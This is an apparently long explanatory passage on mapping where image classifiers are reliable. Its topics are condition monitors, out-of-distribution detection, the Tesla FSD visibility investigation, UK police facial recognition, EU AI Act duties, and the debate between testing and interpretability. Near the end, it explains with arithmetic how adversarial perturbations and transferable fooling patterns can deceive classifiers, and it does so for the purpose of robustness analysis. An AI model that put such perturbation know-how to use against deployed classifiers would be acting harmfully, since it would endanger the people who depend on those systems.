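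Safety claims apply only inside the operating domain. Before the system goes into use, the developer should decide how it will respond to images outside that domain. Hodge and colleagues call for an update strategy that sets out what to do immediately after an alert, how to judge its importance and how to repair the cause. A car on a motorway can't just stop, as a delivery robot often can, and its driver needs time to take over.

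The model may also have failed to learn a sign despite having enough training images of it. New images of that sign resemble the training images, so a monitor that looks for unusual images will probably not flag them. A monitor therefore can't replace the map.

### Sensors and image-quality checks

The most dependable way to find the right cell is to measure the condition, for example with a light meter or a rain sensor. The camera's settings can also serve as a rough light meter. In the SNAP photographs, the correct exposure value was 11 at 1000 lux, and each step down means half as much light, so

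light in lux ≈ 1000 × 2^(EV − 11).

At EV 5 this gives about 16 lux. The real level was 10 lux, so the estimate is accurate enough to choose between bands as wide as the robot's. The brightness of the finished picture is a much worse guide to the light level, because automatic exposure is designed to keep it constant.

Software can also check the picture itself. Many pure white pixels suggest glare, and soft edges suggest blur. Fog reduces contrast predictably. If visibility V is the distance at which 2% of an object's contrast remains, the share remaining at distance d is 0.02^(d/V). If a lane marking 50 metres away has kept 14% of its normal contrast, that implies a visibility of about 100 metres.

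All these checks can give wrong results. Worn paint has low contrast, as fog does, so the software might report fog on a clear day. A light meter on the robot's roof can be in sunshine while the person ahead stands in a dark doorway. A low sun can blot out the part of the picture containing the car in front while hardly changing the average brightness.

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes a monitor that combines several measurements for a self-parking car. While the car is moving, the monitor takes in conditions such as light, rain and fog, with fog divided into five bands from visibility above 1,610 metres to visibility below 60. A Bayesian network, which links causes and effects by probabilities, then estimates how well the object detector is likely to work and how uncertain that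 estimate is.

They also used simulated drives to learn the limits of safe operation. Two of the published rules contradict each other, which shows why someone should read such limits before a car uses them. One rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h in certain light, fog and sun. The other allows speeds above 56.64 km/h in the same light, fog and sun if rain is no heavier than 1.84 cm an hour, so a car travelling at 60 km/h in light rain would be both inside and outside its limits.

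### Classifiers that name the condition

No cheap sensor measures how glare or dust affects the camera. A developer can instead train a second network to sort pictures into conditions such as "clear", "fog" and "glare", or ask a vision-language model to identify the condition. Ünal and colleagues' test of such models, described earlier, provides little evidence of how well these models work after dark.

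Even a fairly good monitor changes the error rates that users experience. Take the classifier that is right on 98% of images by day and 60% by night, in a town where 40% of images are taken at night. If the monitor labels a tenth of the night images as day, then out of every 100 images it will report 64 as day, of which 4 are really night. Accuracy on those 64 is

(60 × 98% + 4 × 60%) / 64 = 95.6%.

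The error rate in the supposed day cell has risen from 2% to 4.4%. A tester can allow for this by sorting the test images by the monitor's answer instead of the true condition. The map's error rates then include the effect of the monitor's mistakes, as long as those mistakes are as common in use as in the test.

A monitor network that receives the same images as the classifier may share its weaknesses. If neither was trained on images of dust, the classifier may miss a car in a dust cloud and the monitor may miss the dust. The tester should therefore measure the monitor's misses and false alarms in every condition, as with the classifier.

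### Out-of-distribution detection

A monitor that names conditions can choose only from its list. Out-of-distribution detection covers methods that flag an input as unlike the data a model was trained on, without naming the difference. One common version works by distance:

1. A network turns a large set of reference images into embeddings, the lists of numbers used in slice discovery.
2. For each of some further familiar images, a program measures the distance to, say, the tenth-closest reference image.
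3. The developer sets a limit that 95% of these familiar images fall within.
4. In use, the program flags any image whose distance is above the limit.

The reference images are usually the training images, but a map's user needs to know whether an image resembles the *tested* ones. A condition can be common in training and missing from the test, or the other way round, so it makes sense to also compare the image with test images from cells where the classifier did well.

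In 2026, Christensen and colleagues applied a similar idea to measured conditions. They learned a boundary from aircraft recordings, and it rejected nearly all the points from a region they had removed. But those points consisted of quantities that matter to the aircraft, whereas photographs can differ in many ways that don't affect the answer, so a detector may flag a new style of coat as readily as smoke.

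False alarms can also outnumber correct ones when unfamiliar images are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images are outside the tested conditions, and that a detector flags 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It will raise 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so 84% will be false. An operator who gets tired of false alarms may raise the alarm threshold, and the detector will then miss more unfamiliar images.

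Some dangerous images don't look unusual. If a pedestrian in dark clothes reflects too little light to show up, the photograph looks like an ordinary picture of an empty street at night. Comparing it with other photographs can't reveal the person, because the information isn't in the picture. The operator needs a light meter and a rule against relying on the camera under those conditions.

### Abstaining when confidence is low

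A classifier can also abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, leaving the decision to a person or another system. Its coverage is the share of images it classifies, and its selective error rate is the share of those classifications that are wrong.

| Confidence threshold | Images answered out of 1,000 | Wrong answers | Coverage | Selective error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 40 | 100% | 4.0% |
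| 0.8 | 850 | 15 | 85% | 1.8% |
| 0.95 | 600 | 6 | 60% | 1.0% |

In this invented example, the strictest threshold removes 34 of the 40 errors but sends 400 images to a person. This helps only if that person has time to look at them and can do better than the classifier. Both figures can differ greatly between cells. A threshold chosen on daytime images might leave most night images unanswered or let through many confident mistakes. The map should show coverage as well as errors for each cell.

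High confidence does not prove that an image is familiar. The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so making every value ten times as large makes the scores ten times as large. Scores of 2 and 1 for two categories correspond to 73% confidence in the first, while scores of 20 and 10 correspond to 99.995%, even though the larger input may resemble nothing in the training data. Misleading cues can also produce unwarranted confidence on ordinary pictures, as with the models that confidently labelled blond men as not blond.

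Abstention has a further weakness in detectors, which draw boxes around objects. If a detector misses a pedestrian entirely, there may be no low-scoring box to trigger abstention, and the output is the same as for an empty road. This is one reason cars need a separate check on whether their camera images are usable.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

A US investigation concerns such a check in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and brakes while the driver supervises. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has degraded. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration suspects that this software fails to recognise poor visibility and to warn the driver appropriately (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

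On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. The agency must complete this stage before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail. NHTSA has linked nine crashes to the problem, one fatal, and is examining six more. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

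Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, so the new monitor would probably have made no difference in the other six.

We can't calculate how often the monitor fails from the crash count alone. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. We would also need a denominator, such as the distance driven with FSD in fog.

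NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, asks for much of what a performance map would contain. Tesla must give the greatest distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear, well-lit conditions and in fog, smoke and glare, with a measure of how severe the conditions are, such as visibility range. If it doesn't have these figures, it must provide comparable test data or explain how performance is expected to change. NHTSA also asks for the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of the visibility monitor, and how many training and test images showed fog, glare or dust.

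Detection distance matters because it limits how fast a car can safely go. The distance needed to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a,

where v is speed, t is reaction time and a is braking deceleration. At 100 km/h, with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 97 metres. If fog cuts the detection distance for a stationary car to 60 metres, the highest speed from which it can still stop is about 73 km/h. A driver who has stopped paying attention needs a longer reaction time, so the safe speed is lower still.

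A correct alarm also has to reach the driver. The letter asks how much time passes between an obstruction coming into view, the system recognising it and the driver receiving an alert. It asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" warning from red to yellow and removed its chime. It also asks about updates meant to reduce false alarms and needless braking, and whether they caused more misses.

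The letter mostly leaves out ordinary darkness. It defines reduced visibility as conditions that the vehicle cannot clear, and a footnote says that headlights may clear darkness and wipers may clear general rain. The list of distances therefore has no entry for night, and even a full answer to NHTSA's request would leave that gap. But headlights don't make every object visible. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that small, dark animals on grey asphalt are hard to detect at night, according to *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, an October 2026 report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

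Tesla's public claims make the limits harder for drivers to recognise. NHTSA's letter quotes Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", made in reply to a post about trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. If that were true, the operating domain would have no limits to warn drivers about. NHTSA also cites Tesla's April 2025 statement that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras, and asks for the tests behind it. Working from raw sensor counts can preserve detail that ordinary processing discards, but it can't restore detail in a pixel that has reached its maximum.

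Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of them to 23 September, including those on individual crashes and past changes to the monitor, but kept the August deadline for the distances. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still under way. NHTSA has not concluded that the vehicles have a defect.

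### Blurred pictures in British police searches

In a police face search, the person who uploads the picture has to judge whether it falls within the tested conditions. The National Physical Laboratory tested the police algorithm on clear photographs, so the error rates it measured apply only to similar pictures.

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS) examined police practice in *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, published in November 2026. According to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which draws on an account in the Guardian, officers had uploaded blurred photographs and frames containing several faces, which made the results less reliable. We can't estimate how much less reliable from the laboratory's figures, because its test contained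 few such pictures.

The stored photographs can be poor too. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a review by Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate found a "sizeable portion" of the custody images collected there between 2019 and 2024 unusable for facial recognition.

Before each search, software could count the pixels between the eyes, measure blur and ask the officer to mark one face if the frame contains several. If a doorbell picture has 25 pixels between the eyes, compared with about 200 in the laboratory's photographs, the software should report that nobody has measured the error rate for such a picture. A police force that wants to use the picture should commission a test on real doorbell images. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*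 reports that the UK's data protection regulator, after auditing five forces, also recommended that police set and use standards for image quality and check accuracy regularly.

A facial recognition system abstains when no candidate's score reaches the match threshold. After the laboratory found in 2024 that false matches were more common in some groups, police raised the threshold, which reduced correct matches as well as false ones. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables of the change that November, then lowered the threshold again later that month after users complained, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

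This leaves much of the protection to the officers who check the results. HMICFRS found that some less experienced investigators didn't understand that they must corroborate a match through further inquiries (summarised in its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*). A match doesn't meet the legal standard for evidence of identity, but about a third of the 779 police database users in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about this. The campaign group Big Brother Watch points to the finding that some officers treated the score as entirely accurate.

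The chance that a match is right depends on how often the person searched for is in the database, so a score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance. For Black women at a threshold of 0.8, the laboratory found that 99.4% of searches returned the right woman when she was in the database, and 9.9% returned someone else when she was not. If one in ten of the Black women police search for is in the database, about 9.9% of all searches will return the right woman and 8.9% will return only other people, so nearly half of the searches that return anyone will point to the wrong person. HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

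### When a change puts the map out of date

A map describes one version of a classifier, with one camera and one threshold. Some changes require a complete new test, while others need only a new calculation.

| What has changed | What the tester should do |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | Rerun every stored test image and suspend the old map until the results are in |
| Only the threshold | Recalculate every cell from the stored scores |
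| The camera, its lens or its image processing | Photograph a few cells again, starting with the weakest, and remeasure the rest if the results differ |
| The people or places in the pictures | Reweight the cells, then check them on a labelled sample from the new setting |
| The size of a face database | Recalculate the false-match rate and confirm it with trial searches |
| The condition monitor | Measure again how often it puts images in the wrong cell |

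Rerunning stored images takes little work because they already have labels. However, developers who consult the same images after every update will gradually tune the model to them, so the tester should withhold some images from the developers and replace part of the set each year. The tester should also compare the versions cell by cell, because an update that corrects 30 old errors and introduces 20 new ones is better on average but could have all 20 new errors in one cell.

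The British police will soon have to test again where their algorithm is reliable. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from Idemia for its planned national system, which HMICFRS wants in place by December 2027. The laboratory's error rates for the present algorithm will not apply to the new one.

### Checking live cases

A map can also go out of date through unplanned changes, such as a scratched lens or new fashions. To detect this, the operator should regularly draw a random sample of live images and have someone label them without seeing the classifier's answers. Complaints can't replace this check because people report only the errors they notice.

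The operator should decide in advance how many errors will trigger an investigation. If the map gives an error rate of 4% and the operator labels 200 independent images a month, the operator should expect 8 errors. A threshold of 15 or more would give a false alarm in about 1.5% of months. It would detect a rise in the error rate to 10% in about nine months out of ten, but a rise to 6% in less than one month in four. Combining several months' results makes small changes easier to detect. Rare but dangerous cells need their own samples, because a random sample may contain no images from them.

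Police forces in England and Wales are supposed to audit 1% of their face searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two forces had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Seven had no auditor, two more had auditors without access to the database, and 22 had sent in an incomplete return or none.

A fixed percentage is also a poor way to set the size of a check. Two forces made more than 25,000 searches in a year, while several made fewer than 1,000. A 1% check would therefore cover at least 250 cases for the largest users and fewer than 10 for the smallest. If an auditor found no errors in the results, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.2% for 250 cases and 26% for 10. Small forces would do better to pool their samples.

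Missed matches are harder to find, because a search that returns nobody gives the auditor nothing to check. To measure them, a police force could submit doorbell pictures of volunteers whose photographs are in a test copy of the database and count how often the search fails to find them.

### What to publish, and what EU law requires

Users need the map, with the number of images and the interval for each cell, and with untested cells marked. They also need the date, model version, camera and threshold to tell whether the map still applies. If the system has a condition monitor, users also need its misses and false alarms.

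British authorities already publish some of this for live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* lists the threshold, number of faces seen and number of incorrect alerts for each deployment. Over three days at the port of Holyhead, one camera scanned 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942 people and gave no alerts, so the 95% upper limit on the false-alert rate is about 0.15%. But the table can't show how many people on the watchlist walked past undetected, and it doesn't break the results down by light or by group.

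The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires some disclosure for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many uses of biometric identification and many medical devices. Article 15 requires the provider to state the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, those instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs on the specific groups of people it is meant for. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. Routinely uploading blurred faces would probably violate this requirement.

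The Act doesn't require a map, so a provider could declare an overall accuracy and describe the effect of poor light in a sentence. As passed, it applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check the Act's current text. Cars mostly fall under separate vehicle-approval rules, and the Act doesn't bind police in Britain.

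## When a performance map can replace knowledge of the mechanism

A tester can choose conditions, measure errors and watch for changes without learning how a classifier arrives at its answers. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such testing is enough to justify relying on the classifier. The answer depends largely on what someone wants to do, because deciding where to use a classifier takes less knowledge than repairing it.

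### The case for relying on tests

The philosopher Alex John London defends opaque programs by comparing them with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its action remains uncertain. Experience and trials had shown that both drugs worked. But treatments based on plausible explanations have sometimes done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

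London therefore wants regulators to limit each program to the tasks on which someone has measured its accuracy, and developers to find the range of conditions in which it stays accurate. This is close to asking for a performance map. His comparison with aspirin works best for a fixed version of a classifier, because aspirin's composition stays the same while a classifier may get new weights every month.

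Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, ask how anyone can be justified in believing a computer's result when no human could check every step. Their answer, computational reliabilism, is that a reliable process justifies the belief, meaning a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four grounds for calling a process reliable:

- checks that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world
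- agreement between different models
- a record of successes and failures
- expert judgement, which they consider weak on its own

They also expect researchers to have reasons for trusting each of these grounds, so a long record of flawed tests wouldn't count.

They wrote about computer simulations, but Durán later extended the account to algorithms in general, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies it to medical AI. One difficulty is that the same process can be reliable under one description and unreliable under another. In a town with few night images, the day-and-night classifier from the first section is fairly reliable across all images, but not on the night images alone. A performance map deals with this by giving each cell its own error rate, though someone still has to choose the right cells.

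Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, asks whether scientists can learn about the world from a model they can't see into. In her view, the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent. She compares two equally opaque networks. One labels photographs of moles as cancerous or healthy, and doctors have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance indicates cancer.

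The other network predicts sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures each of one gay and one straight person, it correctly distinguished them 91% of the time for men and 83% for women. But it relied partly on grooming and on the conventions of profile pictures, so its accuracy was poor evidence for the prenatal hormone theory its makers hoped to support.

Sullivan's argument only partly supports performance maps. The mole classifier is unreliable on darker skin because its training images showed mostly white skin, and a performance map could record that limit. But the other network's high accuracy didn't show why it succeeded, and Sullivan thinks users need at least a rough idea of what a model responds to. She suggests saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the answer. Jensen's *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (2026) discusses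 networks like these as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern without giving its cause. A performance map is also a phenomenological model, because it describes a classifier's errors without explaining them.

For the narrower question of when to rely on a classifier, the argument for maps has six premises and a conclusion:

1. To decide whether to rely on a classifier's answer, a user needs to know how likely it is to be wrong and what an error would cost.
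2. Tests on labelled images measure the error rate in a cell, with a known margin of error, whatever happens inside the network.
3. Nothing else that affects errors varies within the cell, so the measured rate applies to every image in it.
4. The rate stays the same between the test and actual use.
5. The user can tell which cell an image belongs to.
6. Knowing the mechanism would improve the decision only by improving the estimate of the error rate.
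7. Therefore, a user with the map can decide as well as a user who also understands the mechanism.

Critics mostly attack the third and fourth premises. A tester can check them only against differences that someone has thought of.

### The case for looking inside

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that scientists, programmers and the public are right to want more than a record of success. She distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a program. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, with the hardware and data used then.

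The main practical benefit is finding artifacts, which are results the designers didn't intend. For example, cosmic rays can corrupt the data in a telescope carried by a balloon, and nobody could discover this by reading the code. Creel points out that people often have no independent way to check a computed result. This is less of a problem for image classifiers, because people can usually label the pictures, but it still applies to any cell of the map for which nobody has labelled images.

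One of Creel's examples also shows the value of testing. Cosmologists found coding errors in two standard software packages by comparing their results. Creel accepts that one kind of transparency can be enough for a particular goal. Even with a network's code and weights, someone could trace one picture through thousands of artificial neurons and still not know why the network labelled it correctly.

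Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists accept one another's results partly because a colleague can take responsibility for them, and that existing accounts of this trust don't fit programs whose workings nobody can see. A tester can take responsibility for the measurements in a performance map, but not for how the network will behave in conditions that weren't measured.

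Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that for high-stakes decisions, developers should use models people can read instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. A simple explanation will sometimes mislead unless it matches the opaque model everywhere, in which case it could replace the model. Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, especially on records with meaningful entries such as age and blood pressure.

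London considers a general preference for simpler models dangerous, because a less accurate model can harm patients. But he and Rudin could agree on a readable model that did equally well in tests. Whether such a model exists depends on the task, and one is harder to build for photographs because individual pixels mean little. Suppose an opaque model misses 40 of 1,000 tumours and a readable one misses 60. Judged by missed tumours, the readable model is worth choosing only if doctors who can follow its reasoning catch at least 20 more of its misses than they would of the opaque model's.

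### Models that tie on the standard test

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google gave a more direct reason to doubt a good test score. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on some altered pictures, such as pixelated ones. The researchers call the cause underspecification, meaning that the training data and the standard test don't determine which of many equally good rules a network will learn.

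A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Two models can differ in accuracy only on images where they give different answers, so

|accuracy of model 1 − accuracy of model 2| ≤ d,

where d is the share of images on which they disagree. Suppose one model has learned to recognise animals by shape and the other by a shortcut, the background. If shape and background indicate the same label in 99% of the test images, the models' scores can't differ by more than 1 point. At a new site where the two cues conflict in 40% of images, the scores could differ by 40 points.

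These results count against any map that covers only standard conditions. D'Amour and colleagues found the differences by testing, so the results don't show that a tester has to examine the network's internals. Knowing the training method wouldn't have revealed the differences, since all 50 copies shared it.

### A driving network that followed the grass

Around 1991 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, built a neural network that steered a vehicle from camera images. It learned from about four minutes of a person's driving. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* reports that the vehicle swerved as it approached a bridge, and Pomerleau had to grab the wheel. By testing the network's responses to many images, he found that it had been steering by the grass beside the road, which was missing at the bridge.

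*Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (Pomerleau, 1992) gives more support for inspecting the network's mechanism. The two miles of highway used for training had only grass on the left. The patch of grass in the upper left corner of the picture was larger when the vehicle was further to the left, so its size was a good guide to steering. On the 32 of 180 test pictures that showed a guardrail on the left, the network's average steering error more than doubled.

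Pomerleau also drew diagrams of the weights, which showed that the network relied heavily on the upper corners of the picture, where the grass appeared. This suggested why guardrails had caused errors in the test, and it gave a reason to expect trouble from anything else that changed those corners, such as a passing car.

More training on ordinary roads might not have removed the shortcut. Suppose that steering by the grass gives an average error of 1 unit on open road and 10 units on bridges, while steering by the lane markings gives 1.5 units everywhere. If bridges make up 2% of the pictures, the average error from following the grass is

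0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18 units.

That is below 1.5, so training would still favour the grass.

Pomerleau first tried adding random noise to every pixel of the training pictures. This made the network worse, because the noise hid the thin lane markings but not the large patch of grass. He then added or altered whole objects, mostly towards the upper corners, and used the network's weights to choose shapes that would disturb it most. After this training, the error on guardrail pictures was about the same as on the whole test set.

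The first network drove four miles before failing at the bridge. The retrained one drove 21.2 miles on the same highway, including the bridge, before failing where the road changed width. Looking at the weights had helped Pomerleau design the repair, but he had to test the network on the road to find out that the repair worked and that another weakness remained.

In another experiment, Pomerleau trained a network on a stretch of road with no left turns. Inspecting its weight diagram gave little sign of a problem. He then varied the position and direction of the road in the input picture and recorded how strongly the network activated the correct steering output. The resulting chart clearly showed that the network would fail on left turns.

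This chart was in effect a performance map with two axes, though it showed output strength instead of an error rate. It worked because a road's position and direction are obvious things to vary, but the grass beside the road is much easier to overlook.

### A pneumonia model that counted asthma as good news

The second case involves patient records instead of images. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was among the most accurate. But a model made of readable rules had learned from the same data that asthma lowers the risk of death.

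Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which had reduced their deaths, so asthma appeared to lower the risk in the patient data. The researchers decided against using the neural network on patients because it had probably learned this pattern and might have learned others that nobody would notice. Rich Caruana and colleagues described the case in 2015, when they presented readable models that let doctors find and correct such patterns.

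An ordinary test on past patients would not have revealed the danger. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die if they receive intensive care and 20% die if they don't. A model that predicts 5% matches the hospital's records, so the asthma cell of a performance map would look excellent, and adding more records from the same hospital would not change that. If the hospital used the model to send these patients home, 20% of them would die.

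London instead argues that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it to decide who needed that care. If the records had included each patient's treatment, even a simple model could have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. He is right that being able to read a model can't make up for data unsuited to the question. But in this case, people noticed the mismatch because they could read the rule.

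The rule looked wrong only because doctors already knew about asthma. They might have accepted an equally misleading rule about an unfamiliar blood test. A tester could also have found the pattern in the neural network without examining its internals, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and seeing the predicted risk fall. But the tester would have had to think of checking asthma first, whereas someone reading the readable model could find the rule without looking for it.

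### Deciding where to use a classifier

A map can be enough to decide where to use a classifier, because the operator only has to compare the error rate with an acceptable limit. The delivery robot's operator could use miss rates alone to approve the front camera in daylight and reject the side camera in low light. Knowing how the network recognises coats wouldn't have changed either decision.

People affected by a decision may still have a right to know the reasons for it. A patient might want to know why a program recommended a biopsy, and an error rate only partly answers that. *When is black-box AI justifiable to use in healthcare?* treats explainability as one consideration in deciding whether to use a program, but doesn't automatically rank it above the benefits to patients.

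### Predicting failures in untested conditions

An empty cell on the map has no measured error rate. Knowing the mechanism could help predict one, but experiments on vision models have had mixed results.

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI found a failure in CLIP by examining its individual neurons. Some neurons responded to photographs of a thing, drawings of it and its written name, which suggested that a written word could override the object in a picture. When the researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Few testers would have included mislabelled apples on a performance map.

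Another well-known success came from a method that doesn't examine the network's internals. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its answers to 27 students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After they saw explanations of its answers, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

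The explanations came from LIME, which Creel describes as a program that fits a simple model to a classifier's answers on inputs similar to the one being explained. For a picture, LIME hides different parts and records how the answer changes, so its explanations summarise many small behavioural tests.

For a 2022 paper, Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained image classifiers to rely on planted cues, then tested whether three common types of explanation would reveal the cues to someone who didn't know what to look for. The explanations were mostly ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a slightly blurred background. Some also indicated that a classifier relied on a cue when it did not. An explanation that shows no such cue is therefore weak evidence that the classifier doesn't rely on one.

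None of these studies compared looking inside a network with spending the same effort on more tests. A fair comparison would give two teams the same performance map and give one of them access to the network's internals as well. Both teams would predict the error rates in 20 untested cells of the map, and a third team would then measure those rates.

The value of studying the network's internals would depend on how hard it is to collect new images. If a tester can photograph and label 75 cups in an afternoon, there is little reason to study the network first. For images of a rare disease or a sandstorm, a good prediction based on the internals could save months of collection.

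### Repairing faults and resisting attacks

A map shows where a classifier fails but not what to change. A developer can repair the classifier by trying several remedies and measuring performance across the whole map after each one. If each trial takes little time and compute, this may be quicker than finding the mechanism. The companies that improved their face programs after the *Gender Shades* audit had good reason to try changing their training data first.

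Knowing the mechanism helps more when retraining is expensive or could damage other abilities. In 2025, Lorenz Hufe and colleagues traced CLIP's tendency to be misled by text in images to a small set of attention heads, components of the model that pass on information about written words. Switching off those heads, without retraining the model, raised accuracy by up to about 20% on pictures from 100 ImageNet categories with misleading text added, and lowered it by less than 1% on the ordinary pictures. Researchers already knew about the weakness, so the experiment is evidence that knowing the mechanism can help repair a failure, but not that it would have predicted this one.

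Attackers create a different problem, because they can choose changes that random testing would almost never produce. Take a simple classifier that multiplies each of the 150,528 colour values in a small photograph by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose each weight is either 0.001 or -0.001, and an attacker changes each colour value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which people would hardly notice.

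If the changes are random, most of them cancel out, and the score typically moves by

0.01 × 0.001 × √150,528 ≈ 0.004.

If the attacker knows the weights and makes every change push in the same direction, the score moves by

0.01 × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 1.5,

or nearly 400 times as much. A map with an axis for random noise could therefore show a perfectly safe classifier that an attacker can fool at will.

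Someone defending this simple classifier could use its weights to calculate the worst possible change. That calculation is much harder for large networks, so knowing the weights doesn't guarantee a defence. Keeping the weights secret doesn't guarantee one either, because an attacker could develop a fooling pattern on one network and use it on another. Scientific American reports that in 2014 Jeff Clune's team found patterns, such as black-and-yellow stripes classified as a school bus, that fooled networks trained on different data.

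### The conditions for relying on the map alone

A user can decide when to use a classifier from a performance map, without knowing the classifier's mechanism, if five conditions hold: the user can identify which cell of the map an image belongs to, the cell has enough tests, no hidden cause of error varies within it, its error rate is stable, and nobody is choosing images to cause errors.

The condition about hidden causes is the hardest to check. As with street lighting in the first section, a cell's error rate can change if the test images and the images in use differ in a property that the map leaves out. The change is at most t × r, where t is the share of test images whose value of that property would have to change to match the mixture in use, and r is the difference between the highest and lowest error rates across the property's values. Suppose an obstacle detector is wrong on 2%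 of images without a guardrail and 30% of images with one. If no test image has a guardrail but 20% of the images in use do, the error rate rises from 2% to 7.6%, an increase of 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 points, which is the largest change possible for these values of t and r.

The map avoids this problem if either t or r is close to zero. A tester can keep t small by drawing test images at random from actual use. Someone who understands the mechanism may be able to show that r is small, for example because the network ignores the roadside. A tester can also test for this by adding guardrails to pictures and checking whether the network's answers change, but only if it has occurred to the tester that guardrails might matter.

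Even if the mixture never changes, a map user who doesn't know the cause of the errors is at a disadvantage. If guardrails appear in 20% of both the test images and the images in use, the map correctly gives an error rate of 7.6%. A user who knew the cause could stop relying on the detector near guardrails and have an error rate of 2% everywhere else.

A map with the right cells can also mislead if users can't tell which cell a case belongs to. Suppose a mole classifier is wrong on 5% of patients with lighter skin and 25% of patients with darker skin, and a clinic that doesn't record skin colour applies the average to everyone. If one patient in ten has darker skin, the average error rate is 7%, which is too high for patients with lighter skin and less than a third of the true rate for patients with darker skin. A condition monitor that sorts images into the wrong cells causes the same kind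 of error.

A map based on too few tests is misleading mainly when the results look good. Pomerleau took his 32 guardrail pictures on one stretch of road, so they were not independent. If the correlation between their results was 0.3, the design effect was 1 + 31 × 0.3 = 10.3, and the pictures gave about as much information as three independent ones. They could still reveal a large failure, and the swerve at the bridge made that failure more believable. But if the network had steered well on all 32, they would have been far too few to show that it could handle guardrails.

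Stability can fail because of the classifier, the world or the way people use the answers. The pneumonia model's test results would have become obsolete as soon as a hospital used it to decide who received intensive care. Retraining can also make test results obsolete. Suppose copies of a classifier trained in the same way have accuracies in fog that typically vary by 3 points around their average. Two copies would then typically differ by 3 × √2, or about 4.2 points. If the tester measured 80% for the old copy, the new one could plausibly score from about 72% to 88%.

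Attackers can make even an accurate error rate irrelevant. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of the images in a cell, an attacker who can try n independent images will find at least one error with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

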